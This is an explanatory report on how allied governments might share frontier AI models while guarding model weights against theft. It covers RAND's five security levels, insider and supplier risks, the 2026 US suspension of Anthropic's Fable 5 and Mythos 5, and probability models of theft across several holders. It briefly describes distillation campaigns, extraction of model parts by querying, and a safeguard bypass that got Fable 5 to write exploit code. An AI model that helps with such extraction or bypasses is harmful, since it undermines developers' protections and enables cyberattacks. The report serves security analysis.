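# Sharing frontier AI among allies while protecting model weights from theft

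## What would allies share, and what must be kept from thieves?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it, and most governments that want one must get it from somebody else. Allied governments therefore have a reason to help each other, but also a reason to hesitate, because hostile states want the same models and will look for them wherever they are stored.

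An ally might ask an American developer for a copy of its best model to run in a data centre on the ally's own soil. With a local copy, the ally could process confidential records without sending them abroad, and no foreign company could switch the service off. But the model's weights would then be stored in two places, and a thief would need to break into only one of them. If the ally's data centre were less secure, the developer's own spending on security would do much less to prevent theft than it did before. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists extra, less secure copies as a separate route to theft.

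Members of a coalition (a group of allied governments, with or without companies) could share copies of a model, methods for building models, research results, or the use of a model that stays on its owner's machines. Each is vulnerable to theft in a different way.

### Weights, algorithms, results and access

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an answer. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without its developer. The weights are stored in large files, which RAND put at terabytes for frontier models in 2024 and expected to grow.

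The large size of model weights helps the defender, up to a point. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to leave a building through a one-gigabit connection and more than nine days through a ten-megabit one, which gives a security team a chance to notice the transfer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists size as one of the defender's two main advantages. The other is that a machine running a language model has a predictable job, mostly matrix multiplication and text. But users expect to send the model an enormous number of requests every day, and all of them touch the weights. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), copying even terabytes is trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Size therefore makes weights hard to steal only where someone has limited how fast data can leave, and in an ally's data centre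 the ally controls that limit.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up to the 2024 study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) sort them by where they apply. Some improve the initial training, through a better architecture or better data cleaning. Others improve a model after that training, or make a finished model run faster or answer better. A few of these secrets are large, such as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, but many are tiny. Experts at the researchers' workshop said that some of the most transformative ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The RAND study's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

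The protections that work for weights mostly fail for ideas. An owner can keep weights on a few guarded servers and let staff use them only through software that makes copying hard, since most work with a model does not require reading the whole file. Ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who needs them for their job, and limits on network traffic cannot stop an engineer from taking what they remember to another employer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend, so an organisation cannot assume that its most valuable ideas will be the easiest to protect.

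Research results include findings about which experiments worked and measurements of what a model can do. Until they are published, they overlap with algorithmic secrets. Researchers tend to reveal them in conversation, at conferences or over dinner, without any theft. Outsiders can also sometimes infer part of a new model's architecture from published test results, or from the model's answers and how long it takes to produce them.

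With hosted access, the weights stay with the owner. The partner sends requests over a network and gets answers back, while the owner can log the requests, block an account or fix a fault for every user at once. The model's abilities can still leak through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers and so transfers part of its skill without obtaining its weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo from April of that year, which accused actors based mostly in China of distilling American models through proxy accounts. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on the practice that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI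 models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory put the amount taken since 2024 at billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

Those are one government's accusations against its rival's companies, but the method itself is not in doubt, and there are others. Researchers have recovered whole pieces of an OpenAI model just by querying it, as AI Frontiers recounts. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told the magazine that nobody yet has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker cannot extract its secrets, including its weights. In cryptography, he said, decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. Hosted access still gives away far less than a copy of the weights, because a thief has to keep querying the model, the owner can cut off the account, and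 the thief usually gets only an imitation.

### Why a stolen copy is worth so much

A company cannot change stolen model weights the way it can reset a stolen password, because the weights are numbers in a file on somebody else's machine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that when developers publish weights on purpose, websites can later take down the download page, but any copy already made can be stored and posted again. Theft of a private model would have the same effect and possibly a worse one, because the thief could strip out the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, without the legal and commercial pressure that keeps a legitimate developer careful.

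Model weights differ from most trade secrets because they are the finished product. The theft of a chemical formula is just as permanent, but the thief still has to build a factory to use it. Weights hold the result of all the data, computing and engineering that went into training, in a form that runs. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, observes that a competitor could serve a stolen model to customers at negligible marginal cost. According to RAND's study, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model of that generation would take only the model's architecture, which a thief might work out from the weights, and computing power at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A state that wanted to serve millions of users would still need many chips, but a small team of hackers or weapons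 designers would not.

This value lasts only a limited time. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best private models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones. If that gap holds, a thief who steals today's best weights gains less than a year's lead over freely available models. That may be enough for someone planning cyberattacks, but it matters less to a state that wants to lead the field for a decade.

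Such a state might prefer to steal the algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen weights give a thief immediate use of one model, while a stolen method gives it the capacity to build models and can improve every later one it trains. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, methods a year out of date need roughly 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) as much computing power as the newest ones. But a training recipe is useless to a group without chips, data and skilled engineers, unless it can sell the recipe to someone else. Which of a coalition's secrets matters most therefore depends on who is stealing them.

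Much of this is inferred from what weights and algorithms are. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, although other kinds of leaks have happened.

### RAND's five levels

Whether an ally is "secure enough" depends on the attacker, and RAND's study offers a way to specify which one. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, 8 of them in information security, along with government security specialists, security professionals from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published material, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They included an attack if there was evidence that it had been used, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched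 for cases that were not public.

The 38 attack methods fall into nine categories, which include malicious software, stolen credentials, flaws in access controls, interception, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the bribing or coercing of staff. Strong defences in one category do not make up for weak defences in another, since an attacker can bribe an administrator even if a data centre's software is perfect.

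The researchers then defined five classes of attacker and asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for each class against an average technology company with only basic protection. The published scores roughly represent the middle of the experts' opinions and are not calculated averages. The experts judged eight of the attacks to be probably beyond the three weaker classes but within reach of capable states, so a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against these attacks. Finally, the researchers matched each class with a security level (SL) and assigned protective measures to the levels in repeated rounds with the experts.

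| Level | What it means | Resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The system can probably stop amateurs. | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | The system can probably stop most professionals who are looking for an easy target. | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | The system can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with less money but real access |
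| SL4 | The system can probably stop most routine operations by leading state services. | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | One could plausibly claim that the system stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion |

The wording is more cautious for SL5, the highest level, where the claim is only plausible instead of "probably" true. The difference between SL4 and SL5 also depends less on which country is attacking than on how much it wants the weights. Each of the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type.

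The levels from SL3 upward matter most to a coalition worried about theft by states. At SL3, the owner assumes that an attacker may already be inside. It cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, requires them to work through an interface that hinders copying, watches for unusual behaviour and checks its suppliers. Two independent layers of security must protect the weights.

At SL4, the owner no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Physical devices that an intruder cannot reprogram remotely limit how fast data can leave. Where the technology allows, confidential computing keeps the weights inside a protected area of the chip even while the model is running. The owner vets its investors as well as its staff, and increases the number of independent security layers to four.

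At SL5 the number is eight. Except for the copies that serve users, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters the room unsupervised, and hardware and software come from the owner or an extremely reliable source. When security conflicts with keeping the service running, security takes priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A model that answers requests from several allied governments needs an outside connection, and RAND called for new research and purpose-built hardware for that part of the system.

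According to AI Frontiers, Nevo thinks a project needs SL5 only if keeping out a top-priority state operation is critical. Even then, in Nevo's view, the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups working directly with the full weights.

RAND offers the scale as a framework for discussion, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Each level describes the security a system would need to resist a given attacker, whether or not any company has achieved it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed on how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, which would leave little room for a partner's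 engineers. Others thought such a large reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

The study also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign service working in secret. It warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services habitually use state power against organisations there, so a developer that sends a copy abroad has to consider whether its host is such a country. Later work still uses the study's vocabulary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel set of levels for algorithms on the same five classes of attacker. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its name from the top level of RAND's scale and tries to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

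## Why share at all, and what happened when allies were cut off in 2026?

The United States has reason to share its best models with allies despite the risk of theft, because it depends on them for some of what it needs to build the next generation. ASML in the Netherlands makes chipmaking machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and companies in Japan and South Korea supply other parts of the chain.

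### What allies bring

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, starts from this dependence in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield supposes that the US government backs one very large frontier project and asks whether it should invite its allies to join. Belfield thinks it should, and proposes a US-led partnership with the leading AI and chip companies and with democracies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

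Part of the argument for sharing is about money. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did. The data centre for it would need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of electricity (about what a city of a million people uses) and hundreds of billions of dollars, a cost that several governments could bear more easily than one. So far, though, private investors have paid, and developers need allies' chips more than their money. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that the industry's borrowing has far outpaced its earnings, so developers may yet need public money.

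Chips are hard to replace. The United States has paid TSMC large subsidies to build factories in America, but the company plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. China has tried for decades to build its own supply chain, but Belfield says it has not succeeded. Allies also have skilled researchers, especially in Britain and Canada, and cheap, plentiful electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia.

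Allies can also withhold what they supply. If Washington insisted on going alone, Belfield argues, they could pool their chip industry, researchers and power stations in a project of their own. Even if that project never caught up, the American one would lose supplies and some of its lead over China. Belfield doubts that allies would do this, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence and neither Britain nor France could easily take its place. The threat is therefore weak, but it gives an American government that wants a clear lead over China some reason not to go alone.

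Finally, Belfield argues that several governments would run a project more carefully than one. Allies would want to know what they were paying for, so more people would examine risky decisions beforehand. A rival such as China would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since an American president could hardly prepare one in secret with half a dozen partners involved. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and the claim that rivals would have less fear of a surprise attack is especially hard to test.

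Belfield concedes that Washington would have to share decisions and benefits, and that more partners would mean more openings for spies. On the spying risk, Belfield points out that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with allies, and suggests keeping the project's computers on American soil, protected by American agencies. That would remove much of the added risk, but mainly because the allies would hold very little themselves.

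### Sharing benefits without sharing power

Allies can receive the benefits of a project without any power over it. The benefits include use of the model, early access to new versions and a share of the profits. Power means a say in decisions such as when to train a model, whether to release it and whose access to cut off.

Belfield considers sharing power through unanimous decisions, one vote per country, or votes weighted by contribution. Any of these could deadlock the project or leave the United States outvoted, so Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions itself after consulting its partners. An ally could negotiate terms before joining, complain afterwards and, if that failed, leave.

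Neither kind of sharing requires sending weights abroad. Allies can get most of the benefits through hosted access. But to judge a training run before voting on it, a government needs to know when it will start, how much computing power it will use and what data will go into it, and every official who receives those plans is another person a spy could approach.

An ally that receives benefits but has no vote can lose those benefits whenever the leading country changes its policy, as the United States did several times between January 2025 and October 2026.

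### From three tiers to an invitation

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. The rule covered unpublished weights trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

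The framework also sorted countries into three tiers, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restrictions, and all others faced caps on the computing power they could import. Several allies objected to being placed in the middle tier. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the framework before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The laws behind it remained in force, so the government could still restrict a model, but it no longer had a published list of countries to which it had promised preferential access.

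For most of the following year, companies decided for themselves which foreigners could use their models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to help defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. European institutions asked to join, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could even evaluate the model.

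On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was the first EU body due to receive Mythos. The next day Anthropic said it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. CPO Magazine reported that NATO and South Korea's internet security agency were among those that confirmed they would join.

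These were invitations, and some of the invited organisations were still negotiating. An ENISA spokesperson told the Financial Times that "the conditions are still being agreed" (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). Every new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. The model on offer was Mythos Preview; its successor, Mythos 5, came out a week later.

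On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the US government examine certain new models before any other partner saw them. Compliance was voluntary, but the threshold for which models the order covered was classified. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in public law when regulators may demand access to a model.

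### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

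The order made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists every G7 member besides the United States (Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy) among the countries affected. According to the legal commentators whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite, no government had enforced export controls against the use of a running model before. The United States had generally not treated a foreigner's remote use of software on a US server as an export.

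The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Asked in a particular way, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known, and argued that suspending models over a bypass like this would stop almost every new release in the industry. Some press reports described a much greater danger, saying the model had found unknown flaws and produced working attack code.

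Washington had reasons to take the report seriously. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. The version on public sale differed only in its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release such abilities to the public, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. An official who learned ten days later that someone had bypassed the new safeguards could reasonably want to stop the release before investigating.

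According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the investigation found little. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

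Even if the danger had been real, nationality was a poor way to decide who could use the model. An American criminal could have used the same trick as a foreign one, while a French hospital repairing its software posed no particular threat. Foreign spies can also hide behind ordinary accounts. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's commercial coding tool against about thirty organisations. Export law let the government act within hours, but only against foreigners.

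### Who got the models back

Accounts of the restoration differ, partly because some writers use "Mythos" for more than one model. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a limited release of Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported that more than 100 American institutions received access, including large companies and government agencies. Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* described the recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the letter permitting the release also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

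The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported trick in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

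Allied organisations were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic's announcement limits the model to a set of US organisations and describes continuing talks with the government about other American and international partners. A short update above it, dated 1 July, says that access to both models "is now restored", which could be read as meaning for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August, also distinguish between restored access and access for everyone. The directive did not cover Mythos Preview, so, according to Anthropic, partners who already had that older model could keep it.

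| Model | Before 12 June | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, with about 150 more invited | No change | No change | No change |
| Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners | No customers | Approved US institutions | Approved US institutions; talks continue about other partners |
| Fable 5 | The public | No customers | No customers | The public worldwide |

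The public abroad lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks, but allied defenders waited longer for the version built for their work, which had fewer safeguards.

### How allies responded

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Days after the directive, Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both attended the G7 summit in Evian, France. RUSI reports that their meeting with European leaders did not cover the directive and settled nothing. By then the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to judge how severe flaws in AI models are, and the allies had no formal part in those talks.

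Two days before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Stanciuc, drawing on Politico's reporting, described allies as frustrated by Washington's reversals but expected the official programme to barely mention the subject.

Allies did more to find other suppliers. The News International reported within a week of the directive that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for what it called the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission proposed a package of measures to develop European AI tools and computing infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski urged smaller states to pool their resources regionally, which is similar to others' proposals for a project of mid-sized powers.

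These plans were older than the directive. The Commission had reportedly been considering a €100 billion AI research programme in 2024, and by 2026 most G20 countries had a budget for AI under national control. Governments also need more than a week or two to write legislative packages. The cut-off did give supporters of these plans a convincing example.

In September the White House again put US testers first, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies".

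The security argument has some merit. Early testers may learn about weaknesses in software that American agencies also use, and each additional tester is another possible leak. But the British institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so delaying its access also left fewer skilled people looking for problems. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request and that developers could again give Britain early access.

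### What exclusion achieved

The June episode is weak evidence on whether excluding allies prevents theft. The order was a response to possible misuse of a hosted model, and neither the limited release nor the full one involved sending weights to a foreign government. Anyone trying to steal Anthropic's weights would have faced much the same defences on 13 June as on 11 June. The order did reduce what attackers could do through ordinary accounts, but only because Anthropic shut out Americans too.

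The episode is better evidence about trust, because it showed allies that the United States could end their access within hours, without published criteria and without treating them differently from its rivals. Several analysts expect allies to turn to other suppliers as a result. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI, and CEPA, another Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. In a Lawfare essay, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading anyway. None of these sources gives figures showing that many customers have switched.

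Allies would find it difficult to stop relying on American AI. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, by the figures Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. The EU plans four or five large AI data centres with about 100,000 chips each, which together would have fewer chips than the 550,000 at one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American, so even a government trying to escape American control often buys from American companies.

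The more practical alternative is a downloadable model that a country runs on its own machines. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model of this kind. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, which were tested with their usual safeguards removed. The institutes also tested the models on 41 recent flaws in a widely used browser engine. The most serious result was running code of an attacker's choice, which Kimi K3 never achieved and the leading closed models achieved on an average of 20 flaws. A government could do a good deal of routine work with such a model, but its cyber defenders would be worse equipped than those with access to the most advanced American models.

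Excluding allies could also create new targets for theft. If an ally responds by training its own advanced model, it will store the weights in its own data centres, under security that the United States does not control. Those weights would be less valuable than the best American ones while the ally remained behind, but a hostile state could steal them without breaking into an American company. The United States would also have given up the chance to set the security rules in exchange for access.

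Europe has built its own version of an American technology before. Until 2000, the United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of GPS, its satellite navigation system, for civilian users, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, even though most of its countries were American allies and had no particular reason to expect a cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as a warning that allies will pay for duplicates when one country controls something they all need, as Britain did with the atomic bomb after the McMahon Act of 1946 ended wartime nuclear sharing.

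The comparison has limits because a navigation system remains useful for many years after launch, while the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. An ally that built a competitive model once would have to spend far more to stay competitive. Still, Europe kept using GPS after it built Galileo, and ordinary phones now use both. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a similar approach to AI, negotiating guarantees of access to American models while keeping a weaker model at home in case the guarantees fail.

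## How much does each new partner add to the risk of theft?

Each ally that keeps its own copy of a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. The added risk depends mostly on how well the ally protects its copy and how many people can access it. A joint project could even lower the overall risk if it replaced several national ones.

### Attacks that get easier as partners join

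Many of the 38 attack methods in RAND's catalogue work just as well against a company with no partners, but others get easier as more organisations become involved.

A partner that runs a model will rarely keep only one copy of the weights. It makes backups, and its engineers make temporary copies for testing and forget to delete them. The security team may not know that these copies exist, or may guard them less carefully than the main one. RAND gives examples from outside AI. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept the personal data of 17.5 million veterans and service members on a laptop that was stolen. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB stick in the street. It was unencrypted and held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen. Model weights take up much more space, but a forgotten backup server can hold them.

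Each partner also brings its own suppliers, some of whom can reach its data. Attackers based in China got into the US government's personnel office with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. In 2022 a hacking group got into Okta, which manages logins for other firms, through one of Okta's vendors, and from there reached 366 companies. The owner of the weights can check its own suppliers but may never learn who an ally's suppliers are.

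Each new partner also adds staff whom a spy could recruit. RAND points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for and invent an employer whose aims match the target's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to help a supposed campaign to slow it down. In a coalition, a recruiter could pose as an official from another member state, and a request for a file would sound like ordinary cooperation.

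A state can also train agents years in advance and have them apply for sensitive jobs. Employers tend to look for similar qualifications, so an agent whom one laboratory rejects can try the next. If coalition members accept each other's security clearances, the agent needs to get past only the least careful member.

Finally, an attacker can put pressure on a whole organisation. An investor or donor might gain influence over a research institute, then propose a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. Sometimes an organisation's leaders secretly approve the access in exchange for money. Technical defences do little against this, because the people granting access are authorised to grant it.

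### The host government as an insider

The intelligence service of the country where a copy is stored can get a court order, vet the staff, or search an engineer's laptop at the border, so it does not need to break in. If the owner suspects a theft, the police it calls work for the same government as the intelligence service.

Experts told RAND that in some systems, lawyers, administrators or law enforcement may have "break glass" access for emergencies and legal requests, sometimes including all the encryption keys. This access can bypass several layers of defence at once.

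Friendly governments have spied when they had the opportunity. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it for decades to obtain classified information from dozens of countries. A partner's government can also change. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted.

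An ally that stole the weights would more likely want them for itself than for a hostile state. But if its intelligence service made a secret copy, a foreign spy inside the service could steal that copy, and the owner could not protect it because they would not know it existed. The owner also cannot easily keep the service away from the weights, because it is usually the ally's best defence against other countries' spies.

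### A simple model of the risk

Suppose that several organisations hold the same weights, and that thieves succeed against holder i in a given year with probability p_i. If success against one holder has no effect on the chances against another, the probability that all the copies stay safe is the product of the separate probabilities of safety. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

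Nobody knows the true values of p_i, and there are no data to estimate them from because no case of weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The figures below are therefore only illustrations.

| Holders | 1% risk each per year | 5% risk each per year | 10% risk each per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, for one year | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Five, for one year | 4.9% | 22.6% | 41.0% |
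| Ten, for one year | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| Five, for three years | 14.0% | 53.7% | 79.4% |

When each holder's risk of theft is small, the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks, so five holders at 1% each have a combined risk of almost 5%. The three-year figures suit a coalition that keeps sending its partners new models. Old weights lose much of their value within about a year, but a thief who succeeds in the third year gets the newest ones.

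If the existing risk of theft is P, a new partner with risk q adds q(1 − P), because a theft from that partner matters only if nobody else has lost the weights. If each holder has a 5% risk, the second adds 4.75 percentage points and the tenth adds about 3.2. Later partners add less only because the weights are more likely to have been stolen already.

The formula can also help decide where to spend money on security. If an owner with a 5% risk gives a copy to an ally with a 20% risk, the total risk is 24%. Cutting the owner's risk to 1% would lower the total only to 20.8%, while helping the ally cut its risk to 10% would lower it to 14.5%.

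### Where the simple model goes wrong

In the formula, each holder faces the same risk of theft no matter how many other holders there are. That is plausible for routine state hacking, because a leading cyber power could try it against every member of a coalition. But such a power can mount only a few of its most ambitious operations each year, and would probably aim them at the weakest holder.

In the extreme case, an attacker can run only one operation a year. If four holders each have a 5% risk of theft, the attacker's chance of success is 5% whichever it targets, and a fifth holder with the same security would add nothing. But if the fifth holder's risk were 20%, the attacker would target it, and the total risk would rise from 5% to 20%. Under the independent formula, the same partner would raise the total from 18.5% to 34.8%. In both cases a careless partner adds far more risk than a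 careful one, but the number of partners matters less when attackers can make only a few attempts.

Shared suppliers also break the assumption of independence. Suppose five holders each have a 5% risk, and 3 percentage points of it come from one cloud company whose failure would expose them all. The chance of at least one theft is then about 12.6%, well below the 22.6% for independent risks, because the failures tend to happen together. But a shared supplier can also add risk. If the holders kept their separate 5% risks and added a common file-sharing system with a 3% risk of its own, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 22.6% to 24.9%. And if each holder had a different secret, one break-in at a shared supplier could expose every secret.

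### Who pays for the weakest member's security?

If attackers look for the weakest holder, extra spending by the others achieves little. The economist Hirshleifer (1983) studied this kind of problem in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, for public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. In the usual theory, the benefit depends on the sum of the contributions, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. Hirshleifer also considered goods that depend only on the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or only on the largest (the best shot).

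Hirshleifer found that free-riding causes considerably less underprovision of weakest-link goods than of ordinary public goods, and more of best-shot goods. In a weakest-link coalition, a member that neglects its own link cannot count on anyone else to make up for it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this pattern in experiments.

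Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied Hirshleifer's idea to computer security and showed that when members differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefits to costs determines how secure the whole group is. A member's ratio may be low because security is expensive for it, or because it would lose little if the secret got out. An ally with no AI industry of its own and no quarrel with the likely thief might reasonably decide to do less to protect the weights.

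In an illustrative example, three members share the weights, and the chance of keeping them safe is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort that any member makes. All three value the secret at 1, but a unit of effort costs two of them 0.05 and the third 0.20. Each member stops when further effort would cost it more than the added safety is worth. Alone, the first two would aim for 95% safety, while the third would stop at 80%. Extra effort by the first two adds no safety once the third stops, so everyone settles at 80%. The group's total benefit minus total cost is highest at 90%. Moving to that level would leave the third member with a net loss, but the first two would gain enough to make up that loss and still come out ahead.

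Varian found no such shortfall when members are identical, whatever the size of the group. When their costs differ, security gets worse as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a member with very high costs. Members may also disagree about how much effort is enough. If everyone expects the others to do little, each member's best response is to do little too, so a coalition can remain well below the level that even its weakest member would accept.

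A published minimum standard would help with that. Varian showed that making members pay for the losses they cause does not generally produce the right effort in a weakest-link system. Setting a standard of care and penalizing only those who fall below it does. No government is likely to pay the full value of a stolen frontier model, so losing access would be a more realistic penalty.

A standard also requires inspections. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that when members know only their own costs, even the best outcome they can reach by acting separately is inefficient. When an ally says it cannot afford better security, its partners need some way to check whether that is true.

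### Counting people instead of countries

The number of countries in a coalition can be a poor guide to its risk of theft. A partner with twenty carefully chosen engineers may add less risk than another thousand employees at home. In 2014, 5.1 million Americans, about 1.5% of the population, held security clearances. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Stanford News (2017) that vetting often becomes less reliable when more people need clearances.

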